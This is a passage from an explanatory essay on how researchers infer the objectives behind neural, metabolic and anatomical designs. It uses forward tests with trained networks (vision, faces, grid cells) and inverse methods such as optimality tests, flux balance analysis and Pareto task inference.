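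Heap and colleagues found that items from trained models were more abstract, whereas items from random models tended to respond to particular words, so the scores do not show that trained and random models contain the same features. For example, if two separately trained language models both have an item for the word "river", the similarity may not come from either model's training. A good description score is therefore weak evidence that training produced a feature. It is better evidence if the feature responds to many ways of expressing one idea.

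Training may have favoured a feature even if the feature scores equally in trained and untrained networks. If the feature was present by chance at the start, training might preserve it because it lowers the loss, just as selection may preserve the flat head of *A. bartschi* on rock. One can test this by removing the feature from the trained network and measuring how much the loss rises. This test is the counterpart of measuring survival in the wild and has the same weakness, since removing one feature may damage others that share its weights.

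If the trained network scores higher, training caused the difference, which chance and architecture alone can't explain. The feature could still be a by-product of what training selected for, and testing for that takes further work, such as retraining the network on other objectives.

An untrained network is also partly a product of selection, since researchers selected its architecture. Image networks, for example, commonly apply the same small filters across the whole picture, which suits a world where an object stays the same when it moves. If an untrained network of this kind resembles the visual system, training did not select for the resemblance, but the researchers who chose the design may have.

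## Testing a candidate objective by building systems for it

Comparing a network with an untrained copy can show that training produced a feature, but almost any training might have produced it. To find out which objective matters, researchers can train otherwise identical networks for different objectives and see which of them develop the feature. This is a *forward test*, which builds or simulates a system optimised for a candidate objective, whereas an inverse method works backwards from the finished system to infer the objective.

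The water-flow simulations of ichthyosaurs were a partial test of this kind, since they measured the drag of existing shapes. A full forward test would have a computer vary the shape to reduce drag and check whether the result resembled a torpedo.

### How the test works

A researcher first names the candidate objective and its most plausible rivals, then optimises several systems for each. Architecture, experience and learning rule should stay the same so that only the objective differs. The researcher then checks which systems develop the feature and compares them with the natural system, preferably on details that were not used to design the test.

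The results can be used to calculate a likelihood ratio. If 60 of 100 networks trained for objective A develop the feature, and 3 of 100 trained for objective B do, then finding the feature in an animal favours A over B by 20 to 1. But the ratio depends on which designs are included in each hundred. A researcher can inflate it by trying many designs for A and keeping the ones that produce the feature. The ratio also leaves out any objective that nobody thought to test.

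Changing only the objective is difficult because different objectives usually require different training data. A network that learns to identify people needs thousands of photographs of faces, while one that learns to name objects doesn't need any. If only the first network processes faces as humans do, the reason may be its objective or the greater number of faces in its training data.

If systems built for a candidate objective develop the feature, this shows that the objective is sufficient to produce it in systems of that kind, under those conditions. It does not show that the objective was the historical cause. For example, selecting simulated skulls for easy birth might well produce flexible seams, but the sutures of real mammals are older than live birth. A failure to produce the feature is ambiguous too, because the simulated system may lack some condition that the natural one had,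 such as its starting body plan.

When the system is a brain, the candidate objective could be something that learning optimises or something that evolution selected for. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, suggest that different brain areas optimise different quantities, and that these change as the animal grows up. On this view, evolution selected the quantities for their effect on reproductive success, and learning then optimises them within a lifetime. A network trained to recognise objects would model what one area learns to do, and only indirectly what evolution favoured.

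### Networks trained to recognise objects

The method became popular in neuroscience after Daniel Yamins and colleagues used it in 2014 to study the macaque visual system. They trained networks to recognise objects in pictures, then used linear prediction to compare them with neurons in two areas of the pathway that handles recognition. V4 is in the middle of this pathway, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT) is near its end. The middle layers of the network best predicted V4, and the top layers best predicted IT (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*).

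Yamins and colleagues also found that networks better at recognising objects tended to predict IT better. The best one explained about half of the explainable variation in IT responses. Only the weights of the final prediction came from the monkeys' recordings, so the network had no other reason to resemble a monkey's brain. Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT, told The Transmitter that a brain and a computer program are so different that the match need not have happened.

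In *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains* (2023), Kanwisher, Meenakshi Khosla and Katharina Dobs turn this into a general method. Neuroscientists often describe what a brain area does and how, but seldom why it works that way. If networks optimised for a task develop the same peculiarities as people who perform it, those peculiarities may result from optimisation for that task. Kanwisher and colleagues think the method has already explained a good deal about vision and hearing.

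The argument depends on how well the candidate objective compares with its rivals, and the early results on vision look less decisive on this point. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* reports that architecture alone made a network somewhat similar to the human visual system, but the order of the layers matched the order of the brain areas only after training to categorise real-world images. Architecture alone therefore can't explain the ordering, but other kinds of training can also produce it. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares many training tasks and finds that, for most of them, V4 matched a higher layer than V1, the first visual area of the cortex, did. The exceptions included finding edges, solving jigsaws and locating vanishing points, as well as a network with random weights.

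Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues showed in 2021 that some networks trained without object labels predicted responses in the macaque visual areas as well as networks trained to recognise labelled objects. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* tests a different objective, predicting the next moment of visual input from the recent past. A network trained to do this became sensitive to the overall motion of a scene, as the brain's motion area is, and matched the responses of visual neurons more closely than the alternatives it was compared with.

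Colin Conwell and colleagues made the broadest comparison in 2024, testing 224 vision models against recordings from human visual cortex. When they held other factors constant, changing the objective or the architecture made very little difference to how well a model predicted the recordings. Changing the training images made more difference. Conwell and colleagues suspected that the usual prediction methods are too flexible to distinguish between models that differ. If so, a good score is compatible with many objectives and doesn't favour recognition over the others.

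A single score also doesn't show which features an objective explains. In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) tested neural networks for known effects in human vision, one at a time. Some effects, such as an advantage for a figure's overall shape over its details, were already present in networks with random weights. Others appeared after training on object recognition, including Weber's law, by which the smallest noticeable difference in a quantity grows in proportion to that quantity. Effects that depend on seeing three-dimensional shape, or on one object partly hiding another, were missing even from trained networks. Only the effects that appeared after training are evidence for object recognition as the objective, and Jacob and colleagues would need networks trained for something else to show that recognition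 in particular is responsible for them.

### Faces and objects

Part of the human visual cortex responds much more strongly to faces than to other objects. In 2022, Dobs and colleagues asked why the brain handles faces separately. According to *A tale of two lexica*, one possibility was that the separation is an accident of evolution, and another was that it is a good way to solve the problem.

Two networks with the same architecture were trained, one to categorise faces and the other to categorise objects. Each did worse on the other's task than the network trained for it. Features learned for telling people apart are therefore of limited use for telling chairs from dogs, so a network that does both tasks may benefit from processing faces and objects separately, if it has room for both.

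The more telling experiment trained a single network on both face and object recognition. Dobs and colleagues found that removing the units that mattered most for faces impaired face recognition much more than object recognition, and removing the units that mattered most for objects had the reverse effect. The network had separated the tasks, although its design allowed it to use every unit for both. When the researchers replaced faces with other categories, such as food or cars, networks separated the tasks to varying degrees.

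The joint objective of recognising faces and objects passes this test. There is now less need to explain the brain's separate face area as an accident of evolution, though brains might still have inherited it for some older reason and kept it because it worked. Removing units is also a stronger test than measuring what they respond to, because face-selective units, such as those in untrained networks, may not help a network recognise anyone.

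A 2023 follow-up by Dobs and colleagues addressed the problem of unequal experience. People are unusually bad at recognising upside-down faces, and psychologists had often taken this as a sign that face recognition works by special rules. Networks trained to identify faces had the same weakness, but networks trained on objects did not, even when they also learned to detect faces and saw as many of them as the first group. The difference must therefore come from what the networks were trained to do with faces.

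Dobs and colleagues then varied the task. A network trained to distinguish cars was worse with upside-down cars, and one trained on upside-down faces was worse with upright ones. So difficulty with inverted images seems to follow from learning fine distinctions among things that nearly always appear the same way up. This is probably the clearest forward test in the literature, because the networks trained on rival objectives had matched experience and the feature changed when the task changed.

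The method can also identify by-products. Evolution probably did not favour seeing faces in objects such as electrical sockets for its own sake. To study this tendency, Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, trained networks on different combinations of identifying faces, detecting faces, categorising objects and detecting objects, then compared them with magnetic recordings of human brain activity. Networks that had learned to categorise objects matched the human responses to these illusory faces better than those that had not. Only a network trained both to identify faces and to categorise objects relied on eye-like features when it mistook an object for a face, much as people do. The illusion may therefore come from combining these two useful skills.

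### Grid cells

The longest dispute about a forward test concerns *grid cells*, neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region important for navigation. Each grid cell fires when the animal is in any of many places, and those places form a hexagonal lattice across the floor, like the centres of the cells in a honeycomb. Grid cells are grouped into modules. All the cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. An animal has a handful of modules, and the lattice spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one to the next.

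Most neuroscientists think that grid cells serve *path integration*, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, removing a type of receptor disrupted grid cells but left other position-sensitive cells intact, and the animals became worse at path integration. This shows what grid cells do now, but not why a brain should use hexagonal lattices for the job when many other codes would work.

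Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a recurrent network, in which activity at each step feeds into the next, to compute its position from its speed and direction. The network had only 100 units, and some of them became active at positions that formed a regular lattice. The lattices were square or rectangular in square arenas, unlike those of most real grid cells, and closer to the real pattern in triangular and hexagonal arenas.

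Path integration was not enough to produce these lattices. Cueva and Wei also added noise to the units and penalised activity, as a stand-in for the energy that neurons use. When they removed either, the lattices disappeared. Their result therefore supports path integration only in combination with these two conditions, which are reasonable in a model of a brain but go beyond the objective itself.

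In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a larger network to produce outputs that imitated *place cells*, neurons in the hippocampus that typically fire when an animal is in one or a few places. They reported in *Nature* that lattices like those of mammals had emerged in "a generic network trained to path integrate". Sorscher, Mel and colleagues checked the units with a grid score in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). The score measures how much better a map of a unit's activity matches itself after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees than after turns that would leave a hexagonal pattern misaligned with itself. They found that the units scored no higher than maps of smoothed random noise.

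#### A theory of the lattices

Sorscher and colleagues then varied the target outputs and the constraints on activity in three architectures, and got the same results in all of them:

| Shape of the target place cells | Constraint on activity or connections | Pattern learned |
|---|---|---|
| Broad bump | None | Square |
| Bump with an inhibitory surround | None | Irregular |
| Bump with an inhibitory surround | No negative values | Hexagonal |

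Their explanation uses waves. A layer that has to reproduce the target outputs with little activity will favour the waves that are strongest in those outputs. For a place cell on a line, with a centre of width σ₁ and strength α₁ and a surround of width σ₂ and strength α₂, the strength of the wave with frequency k is proportional to

F(k) = α₁σ₁ exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − α₂σ₂ exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

With no surround, F is largest at k = 0, so the favoured pattern is a constant level that never repeats. With widths of 1 and 2 and strengths of 1 and ½, F is zero at k = 0 and largest at k ≈ 0.96, so the favoured pattern repeats every 2π/0.96, or about 6.5 units.

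On a floor, waves of this length can run in any direction, so the layer can combine them into many different patterns. One reason a ban on negative activity favours hexagonal patterns over square ones is that they need less constant background activity, which carries no information about position. Three equal waves whose directions are 120 degrees apart add up to a hexagonal pattern with values from −1.5 to 3, and adding a constant 1.5 removes the negative values. Two such waves at right angles add up to a square pattern with values from −2 to 2, which needs a constant 2.

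This explanation does not involve movement. One of the three architectures had no recurrent connections and never integrated a path, yet it also learned hexagonal lattices. Under the forward test, the lattice is therefore weak evidence for path integration, because a rival objective, encoding position for place cells with surrounds, also produces it.

#### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested how often training networks on path integration produces grid cells when the design is not chosen with grid cells in mind. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the architecture, the target outputs, the learning algorithm and other settings. They counted a network as a path integrator if its position error was under 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one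 unit had a grid score above 0.8.

Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, but few had even one grid cell. Training on plain coordinates or simple bumps did not produce any. Grid cells appeared only when the training target was a particular kind of bump with a surround, and that target did not improve path integration. In one search of 1,086 networks with similar targets, only one network scored better than those trained on the target that produced grid cells. Two others with the same settings as that network but different random starting weights did poorly.

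Real place cells differ in width, and many fire in several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave their target outputs the same variety, the networks tracked position as accurately as before, but the grid cells disappeared. When grid cells did appear, the width that the researchers had chosen for the targets determined the spacing of the lattices. Each network also learned one module, whereas animals have several.

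Sorscher and colleagues answered in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that hexagonal grids emerge robustly when their theory predicts them and fail to emerge when it does not. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues replied that the theory describes the target outputs and explains little about path integration, and they also disputed its accuracy. Sorscher and colleagues had shown that grids survive changes to the width of the target, but only for widths between 11 and 13 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues tested widths from 8 to 20 cm in networks of the same size and found that grids appeared at some widths but not at others. In their networks, forbidding negative activity also increased square patterns more than hexagonal ones.

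The two groups also disagreed about simple bumps without a surround. Sorscher and colleagues released code that produced square lattices from them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these lattices depended on heavy dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, and on particular learning rates. With less dropout, the lattices vanished but path integration stayed as good. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) had reported something similar in a network that navigated by sight and had no memory. A low learning rate with strict limits on each update gave hexagonal lattices, and a higher rate gave four-sided ones. In these cases, the shape of the lattice depended on the training settings, even though the objective stayed the same.

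The groups seem to agree on more than their tone suggests. Sorscher and colleagues themselves describe outputs with a surround as essential. The groups disagree about whether the result is fairly summarised as grid cells emerging from path integration. Schaeffer and colleagues have the better case on that point, because path integration and hexagonal lattices can each occur in a network without the other.

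Evolution did not draw its designs from these 11,000 networks, though, so the share of them with grid cells is not the probability that a brain selected for path integration would have grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington point out that needing finely tuned settings does not rule out the explanation, because a brain could have those settings. They consider the unrealistic place cells a more serious problem, because without a surround in those cells the explanation lacks the step that produces the spacing.

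Comparing the networks with recordings from mice was inconclusive. An earlier study had found that such networks predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues were puzzled that networks with so few grid cells could do this. They noticed that networks whose activity varied in more independent directions scored higher, perhaps because a linear prediction then has more signals to combine. They called this preliminary, but it is a good reason to check for particular features as well as an overall score.

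#### What path integration adds

Much of the argument was about hexagons, but Dorrell and Whittington think the arrangement of cells within a module is more revealing. Networks optimised only to encode position can develop hexagonal lattices, but some of the lattices are rotated by 30 degrees relative to others. In real modules, all the lattices have the same orientation, as they do in networks that are also required to path-integrate.

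The reason is easiest to see from the update that path integration requires. If g(x) is the pattern of activity at position x, a step Δx must turn it into the pattern for the new position. In one of the models they review, by Dorrell and colleagues, this means that

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x) for every x

where W(Δx) is a table of connection weights that depends on the step but not on the starting point. If all the cells in a module share one lattice, the rule is simple. When a cell is active and the animal steps north, the next cell to fire is the one whose lattice lies a step further north, and this holds anywhere in the room. With lattices at different angles, the next cell would depend on where the animal was.

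Shared lattices are inefficient if the only objective is to encode position. If one cell responds identically at two places, so does every other cell in the module, whereas cells with differently rotated lattices could distinguish them. Alignment is good evidence for choosing between the two objectives because it helps path integration but makes encoding position less efficient. The hexagon is a poor feature to test because both objectives can produce it.

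Several modules together can distinguish places that a single module would confuse. In a corridor, for example, one module might have three cells and repeat every three steps, while another has four cells and repeats every four. Their seven cells give twelve positions distinct combinations. Yet most training objectives produce only one module. According to Dorrell and Whittington, these objectives keep rewarding a network for pushing apart the codes for places it already distinguishes well.

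Their alternative penalises each pair of places by exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between their codes. Moving a pair of identical codes one σ apart lowers this penalty by 0.39, while moving a pair from 3σ to 4σ apart lowers it by only 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on separating places whose codes are still similar, and several modules emerge. The researchers know of only two models in which several aligned modules are the best solution without being built in. One is by Dorrell and colleagues, and the other is by the earlier critics, Schaeffer and colleagues, who used the same penalty.

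The review concludes that path integration, a code that distinguishes many places, and low, nonnegative activity together account for aligned hexagonal modules. The conclusion is plausible, but the reviewers are assessing a penalty they proposed themselves, and everyone who added a condition to these models knew what grid cells looked like. A confirmed prediction about something nobody had yet measured would be stronger evidence. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete point out that older, hand-built models did make such predictions. Those models predicted, for example, that the relations between pairs of grid cells stay the same across environments and states of the animal, which experiments later confirmed.

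The trained networks also work differently from brains. Besides grid cells, brains have cells that combine a grid pattern with a preferred direction of movement, and measured connections suggest that these cells shift the activity along as the animal moves. No trained network has been shown to work this way. In ordinary recurrent networks, units that respond in parallel bands do the path integration, and the networks can work without their grid cells. So even where a network has lattices like an animal's, optimisation may have produced them for a different reason. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

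### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete blamed the grid-cell results partly on path integration being too easy, since networks can succeed at it in too many ways. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins had already generalised this idea in *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience*, first posted in 2021. Their *contravariance principle* is that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can perform it, and the more alike those systems are likely to be. Someone who wants a network to resemble a brain should therefore give it a demanding task instead of a simplified one.

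The first half follows almost from logic alone. If one task requires everything that another does and more, every system that can do the harder task can also do the easier one, but not the reverse. For example, many tricks can tell bananas from tomatoes, but most of them fail when a system has to recognise a thousand kinds of object from any angle.

The second half does not follow, because a harder task can have fewer solutions and still produce less convergence. Suppose that 90 designs of type A and 10 of type B can do an easy task. The probability that two designs drawn at random are the same type is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. If a harder task eliminates 80 of the A designs and none of the B designs, ten of each remain and the probability falls to 50%. Cao and Yamins must also assume that difficulty usually eliminates whole types, which may often be true but has to be checked case by case.

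The principle also assumes that the brain performs the harder task. This became a practical problem when image classifiers began to match or exceed people on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2023, Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that as networks had become more accurate on ImageNet, they had become worse at predicting the activity of neurons in IT. Yamins and colleagues had found the opposite trend nine years earlier. Maps of neural activity indicated that the more accurate networks relied on different parts of the pictures than the neurons responded to.

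A defender of the principle can answer that labelling ImageNet is the wrong task. A background or a texture can give away the label, and beyond some point a network may gain accuracy mainly by finding clues that monkeys and people ignore. On this view, the task has become harder in a way unrelated to what visual systems were selected to do. The answer is fair, but it makes the principle hard to use for identifying an objective, because we would have to know what the brain was selected to do before we could tell whether a harder task should make a network more like the brain.

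Linsley and colleagues also trained networks to rely on the same parts of pictures as people do, and higher accuracy then no longer meant worse predictions of IT responses. Even a task as hard as ImageNet can evidently be solved in at least two kinds of ways, and the extra training pushed the networks towards the more human one.

Later results mostly point to a plateau. In work presented in 2025, Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf trained and tested more than 600 vision models under controlled conditions. As the models and their training datasets grew, the models kept getting closer to human behaviour in recognising objects, but their match with neurons in the primate visual system levelled off. The same year, Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre argued that the match between vision models and primates had levelled off or worsened as the models reached human accuracy.

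Shen and colleagues found that better classifiers were more similar to human brain scans, which seems to conflict with this. But a correlation across hundreds of models of very different ability can be positive even if the trend flattens or reverses among the best ones. Brain scans also average over large numbers of neurons, so they may not show differences that appear in recordings from IT.

In 2025, Josephine Raugel and colleagues separated some of the possible causes. They trained versions of one vision model, DINOv3, that differed in size, amount of training and kind of images, and compared each version with human brain recordings. Every version had the same objective, which used no labels. All three factors affected the similarity, and the largest models trained on the images closest to what people normally see were the most brain-like. Much of what makes a network resemble a visual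 system can therefore vary while its objective stays fixed. If a forward test changes the training images along with the objective, researchers may mistake an effect of the images for an effect of the objective.

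## Recovering the objective from choices and trade-offs

A forward test can only evaluate objectives that somebody has thought of. An *inverse method* takes a system's behaviour or structure as input and returns the objectives under which that behaviour or structure would be optimal.

The simplest input is a choice. Imagine an animal that decides where to feed and values each patch at

food − w × risk

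where w is how much food it would give up to avoid one unit of risk. We want to find w by watching the animal choose. Suppose one patch offers 4 units of food and 1 of risk, written (4, 1), and another offers (2, 3). The first is worth 4 − w and the second 2 − 3w, so the first is better for every w above −1. Unless the animal likes danger, it will take the first patch, and we learn nothing about w. Now offer it (4, 3) and (2, 1). These are worth 4 − 3w and 2 − w, which are equal at w = 1. If the animal takes the first patch, w is below 1, and if it takes the second, w is above 1.

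The dividing line is different for other pairs. For (3, 3) and (2, 1) it is at ½, because the riskier patch offers one more unit of food for two more units of risk. If we already know that w is between 0 and 1, each well-chosen pair can halve the range, so ten pairs would fix w to within about 0.001.

An objective is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the available kind could single it out from its rivals. We can't identify w from the first pair, even after a thousand repeats, but we can if we are free to choose the pairs.

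This assumes that the formula is right. If the risky patches were always the distant ones, much as size and colour go together in Sober's toy, w could equally measure a dislike of walking. It also assumes that the animal picks the patch it values more. An animal that always chose the worst patch on some scale of value would behave exactly like one that always chose the best patch on the reverse scale. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations does not remove this ambiguity, because "always chooses the best" and "always chooses the worst" are about equally simple.

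The uninformative first pair is useful here. If we are sure the animal likes food and dislikes risk, it has no good reason to take (2, 3), so taking it would be a sign that the animal chooses badly.

### Is the system near an optimum?

Evolution may not have brought a system to its optimum, or may have been optimising something else. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, turn the assumption of optimality into a hypothesis that data can contradict. Let θ be the system's settings, such as the position and steepness of a neuron's response curve, and let U(θ) be how well a system with those settings would do on the candidate objective. They suppose that real systems have settings drawn with probability

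P(θ | β) = exp(βU(θ)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0 all settings are equally likely, which is the null model of no optimisation. As β grows, the draws concentrate on settings that do well. The test asks whether some positive β fits the data significantly better than zero does, so the system does not have to be perfect to pass. It only has to be better than random settings would usually be.

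Suppose three possible designs score 0, 1 and 2. At β = 0 each has a probability of one third, and the average score is 1. At β = 2 the probabilities are about 2%, 12% and 87%, and the average rises to 1.85. Młynarski and colleagues put such averages on a scale where 0 is the average for random settings and 1 is the best possible, so the average of 1.85 becomes 0.85.

The method was tested on 250 neurons from the first visual area of the macaque cortex. The candidate objective was sparse coding, which favours neurons that respond strongly to a few natural images and hardly at all to the rest. Of the 250 neurons, 204 scored above 95% of a million random filters, when about 12 would do so by chance. The whole population got 0.69, but one group of 135 neurons got 0.94, another of 95 got 0.52, and the last 20 were near zero. The low-scoring neurons may be subject to other constraints or serve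 another objective. A varied population might also serve the animal better than one in which every neuron is sparse.

Data from 117 cells in the rat retina made it possible to compare rival objectives. Under predictive coding, a cell should signal only the difference between the present light and what the recent past predicts, and the cells scored 0.85 on this objective. The rival objective was to transmit as much as possible about the light at each moment. The best estimate of β for this objective was negative, meaning the cells did worse than random settings. A comparison like this is more informative than passing a test on one objective, because random settings are easy to beat.

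How optimised a neuron looks depends on the range of settings the researcher allows. If that range includes many settings that would be useless for any purpose, almost any working neuron will look optimised. Młynarski and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the range and how the settings are described can affect the result.

The candidate objective can also be too flexible. Młynarski and colleagues tested whether 126 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* lie where they need the least wiring to reach their muscles. They counted the wiring for each connection as its number of synapses multiplied by its length to the power ξ. Theory does not fix ξ, so they estimated it from the same worms. The neurons scored more than 0.9 for optimality, with ξ at 1.6 for connections to muscles and 1.9 for connections to sensors. For connections between neurons, ξ is about 0.5. One adjustable number for so many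 neurons gives the objective little freedom, but the differences in ξ are hard to explain if the objective is simply to save wire, because ξ should then not depend on what is at the other end. Młynarski and colleagues suggest that connections to muscles and sensors matter less than those between neurons. They also warn that an objective with a completely free shape could be fitted to any system by assuming that the system is optimal.

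### Eleven objectives for a bacterium

Metabolism suits inverse methods because biologists know most of the reactions involved. In *flux balance analysis*, a researcher lists a cell's reactions and the rate, or flux, of each. In a steady state the cell uses up every substance as fast as it makes it, so

N v = 0

where v is the list of fluxes and N records how many molecules of each substance each reaction makes or uses. Many sets of fluxes satisfy this equation. The researcher chooses an objective, such as maximum growth, and calculates which of them is best.

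Schuetz, Kuepfer and Sauer (2007), in *Systematic evaluation of objective functions for predicting intracellular fluxes in Escherichia coli*, compared 11 objectives on a model of the bacterium with 98 reactions and 60 substances. They tried each objective alone and with eight kinds of added constraint, which gave 99 combinations. They then compared the predictions with real fluxes in six growth conditions, which researchers had measured by feeding the bacteria glucose labelled with a heavier form of carbon. No objective was best in all six:

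| Growth condition | Best objective without added constraints |
|---|---|
| Plenty of glucose, with oxygen or nitrate | ATP per unit of flux |
| Plenty of glucose, without either | Nearly all did about equally well |
| Scarce glucose or ammonium | Total yield of ATP or of new cell material |

ATP is the molecule that carries energy around the cell. ATP per unit of flux is the ATP flux divided by the sum of the squares of all the fluxes. That sum is a proxy for the resources needed to make enzymes. This measure can rank routes differently from total yield. If one route makes 20 ATP from some glucose and its squared fluxes add up to 40, while another makes 8 ATP from the same amount and its squared fluxes add up to 10, the first has the higher yield but the second has more ATP per unit of flux (0.8 compared with 0.5).

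The real bacteria similarly switch between using glucose efficiently and wasting some of it. With plenty of glucose and oxygen, they turned 58% of their acetyl coenzyme A, a key intermediate, into acetate and excreted it, although they could have extracted more energy from it. When glucose was scarce, they excreted none. Only the per-flux objective predicted this excretion without added constraints.

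Other objectives also predicted the acetate once Schuetz and colleagues limited how much oxygen the cell could take up. Maximising total ATP worked with any limit below about 15 units, and earlier measurements had put the real limit between 11.5 and 14.75. Maximising growth did worse, since it needed a limit that was unrealistically low or finely tuned. The fluxes therefore fit both a cell that economises on enzymes and a cell that maximises ATP but is short of oxygen. An inverse method can easily mistake a constraint for part of the objective, and independent measurements of the constraint may not resolve the ambiguity.

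The switch between objectives does not mean that natural selection changed its mind either. Reproductive success was presumably the objective throughout. A bacterium surrounded by food may leave more descendants by growing fast, and one that is short of food by wasting nothing. On this reading, the 11 candidates are stand-ins for reproductive success that work in different conditions. The condition with neither oxygen nor nitrate is like the choice between (4, 1) and (2, 3). The cell has so few workable routes that almost any objective leads to the same fluxes. (Some of the measurements there were also imprecise, which made it easier for every objective to fit.)

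Researchers can infer an objective without first listing candidates. *Optimization-based framework for inferring and testing hypothesized metabolic objective functions* presents ObjFind, a program that models the cell as maximising a weighted sum of its fluxes and searches for weights that would explain the measurements. A high weight is consistent with the cell maximising that flux. But different weights can make the same fluxes optimal, just as every w below 1 leads the forager to the same patch, so it is safer to report the whole range of weights that fit.

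### Tasks as corners

Most systems perform several tasks, and nobody knows in advance how much each one matters. Pareto methods, which come from economics, partly avoid this problem. They remove every design that some other design beats at all the tasks, leaving the *Pareto front*. *Evolutionary Tradeoffs between Economy and Effectiveness in Biological Homeostasis Systems* explains that one does not need to know how performance at the tasks combines to determine fitness, as long as doing better at each task raises fitness.

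In 2012 Oren Shoval, Uri Alon and colleagues assumed that each task has a single best design, called its *archetype*, and that performance at the task falls with distance from the archetype, equally in every direction. They showed that the front is then a simple shape with the archetypes at its corners, such as a line segment for two tasks, a triangle for three or a tetrahedron for four. *Pareto optimality, economy–effectiveness trade-offs and ion channel degeneracy* adds that this should hold however many traits one measures.

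In an example with three tasks, imaginary birds have beaks that vary in depth and length, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The best beak for catching insects is at (0, 0), the best for cracking seeds at (10, 0) and the best for drinking nectar at (0, 10). These three points, called archetypes, form a triangle. A bird at (8, 8) is 11.3 units from the insect archetype and 8.2 from each of the others. A bird at (5, 5) is closer to all three, at 7.1 units, so it does better at every task, and selection should remove the first bird. For any design outside the triangle, the nearest point on the triangle is better at all three tasks. Inside the triangle, a bird that gets better at one task always gets worse at another.

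A bird's position can also be used to infer something about its way of life. Suppose performance at each task falls with the square of the beak's distance from that task's archetype, and fitness is a weighted sum of the three performances. The best beak is then the weighted average of the archetypes. With weights of 0.5 for insects, 0.3 for seeds and 0.2 for nectar, it is at (3, 2). Someone who knew the archetypes could calculate the weights from a beak at (3, 2).

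Usually nobody knows the corners either, so researchers fit a triangle or other figure to the data and look at what the animals near each corner do. Pallasdies, Norton and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Optimization*, describe a study of how *C. elegans* moves. The worm's movements, plotted by speed and direction, filled a triangle whose corners the researchers identified as roaming, dwelling and resting. The natural interpretation is that the worm trades off exploring, using the food it has found and saving energy. This is plausible, but researchers can get only the corners from the data and have to infer which task each one represents.

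There can also be fewer corners than tasks. If the best beak for preening lay at (3, 3), preening would not add a corner, however much it mattered.

### False triangles

Some triangles don't come from trade-offs between tasks. If animals only eat, sleep and move about, and we record the share of the day each animal spends on each activity, the three shares always add up to 100%, so any set of these animals will fall inside a triangle.

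Ancestry can also produce a triangle. The usual test fits the tightest triangle around the data and compares the triangle's area with the area inside the data's outline. It then shuffles each trait among the species and repeats the calculation. If the real data fit a triangle much better than the shuffled data, the result is significant.

Suppose that three equally large families of birds drifted to (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), and each species stayed close to the rest of its family. A triangle fits these birds almost perfectly. Shuffling gives some birds the depth of one family and the length of another, and about one in nine ends up at (10, 10). The shuffled birds occupy the four corners of a square, and a triangle fits them worse because the smallest triangle around a square has twice its area. The test will therefore report a trade-off among three tasks, although the birds only drifted.

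Sun and Zhang (2021), in *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference*, tested Pareto task inference (ParTI), the standard version of the method, on real and simulated data that lacked evolutionary optimisation. They found extremely high rates of false positives, caused partly by shared ancestry among species or populations and partly by the number of choices the method leaves to the analyst. They consider this freedom equivalent to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one is significant, and concluded that almost all results from ParTI are in doubt. Mikami and Iwasaki published a similar criticism about ancestry in the same year.

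Adler, Tendler and colleagues (2021), a group that includes Alon, replied that the criticisms were "baseless". They presented a new way to control for ancestry and reported that published findings still held, but this does not show that the old test was valid. Pallasdies and colleagues, who recommend Pareto methods, also say that shuffling overstates significance because it assumes that traits would otherwise be uncorrelated. The critics seem to be right about the test, but any particular triangle may still be real.

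Even a real triangle does not prove that selection produced it. *ParTIpy*, which introduces a program for this kind of analysis, states that the method assumes evolution drives systems towards the Pareto front.

A safer approach is to name the tasks first and calculate the front from a model. Keeping the total length of a neuron's branches short saves material, but direct routes to each connection carry signals faster. Chandrasekhar and Navlakha, whose work Pallasdies and colleagues review, found that real neurons from several species and brain regions lie close to the best possible compromises. Different types of neuron sit at different points along the front, and speed presumably matters more for those with urgent jobs. The neurons could have been far from the front, so this result is more convincing than a triangle whose corners were named afterwards.

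A similar analysis covers cells in the medial superior olive, which detect when signals from the two ears coincide. These cells detect coincidence almost as well as possible, and save energy only where this does not harm performance. The analysis ranks two known objectives, which is a more modest aim than discovering them.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

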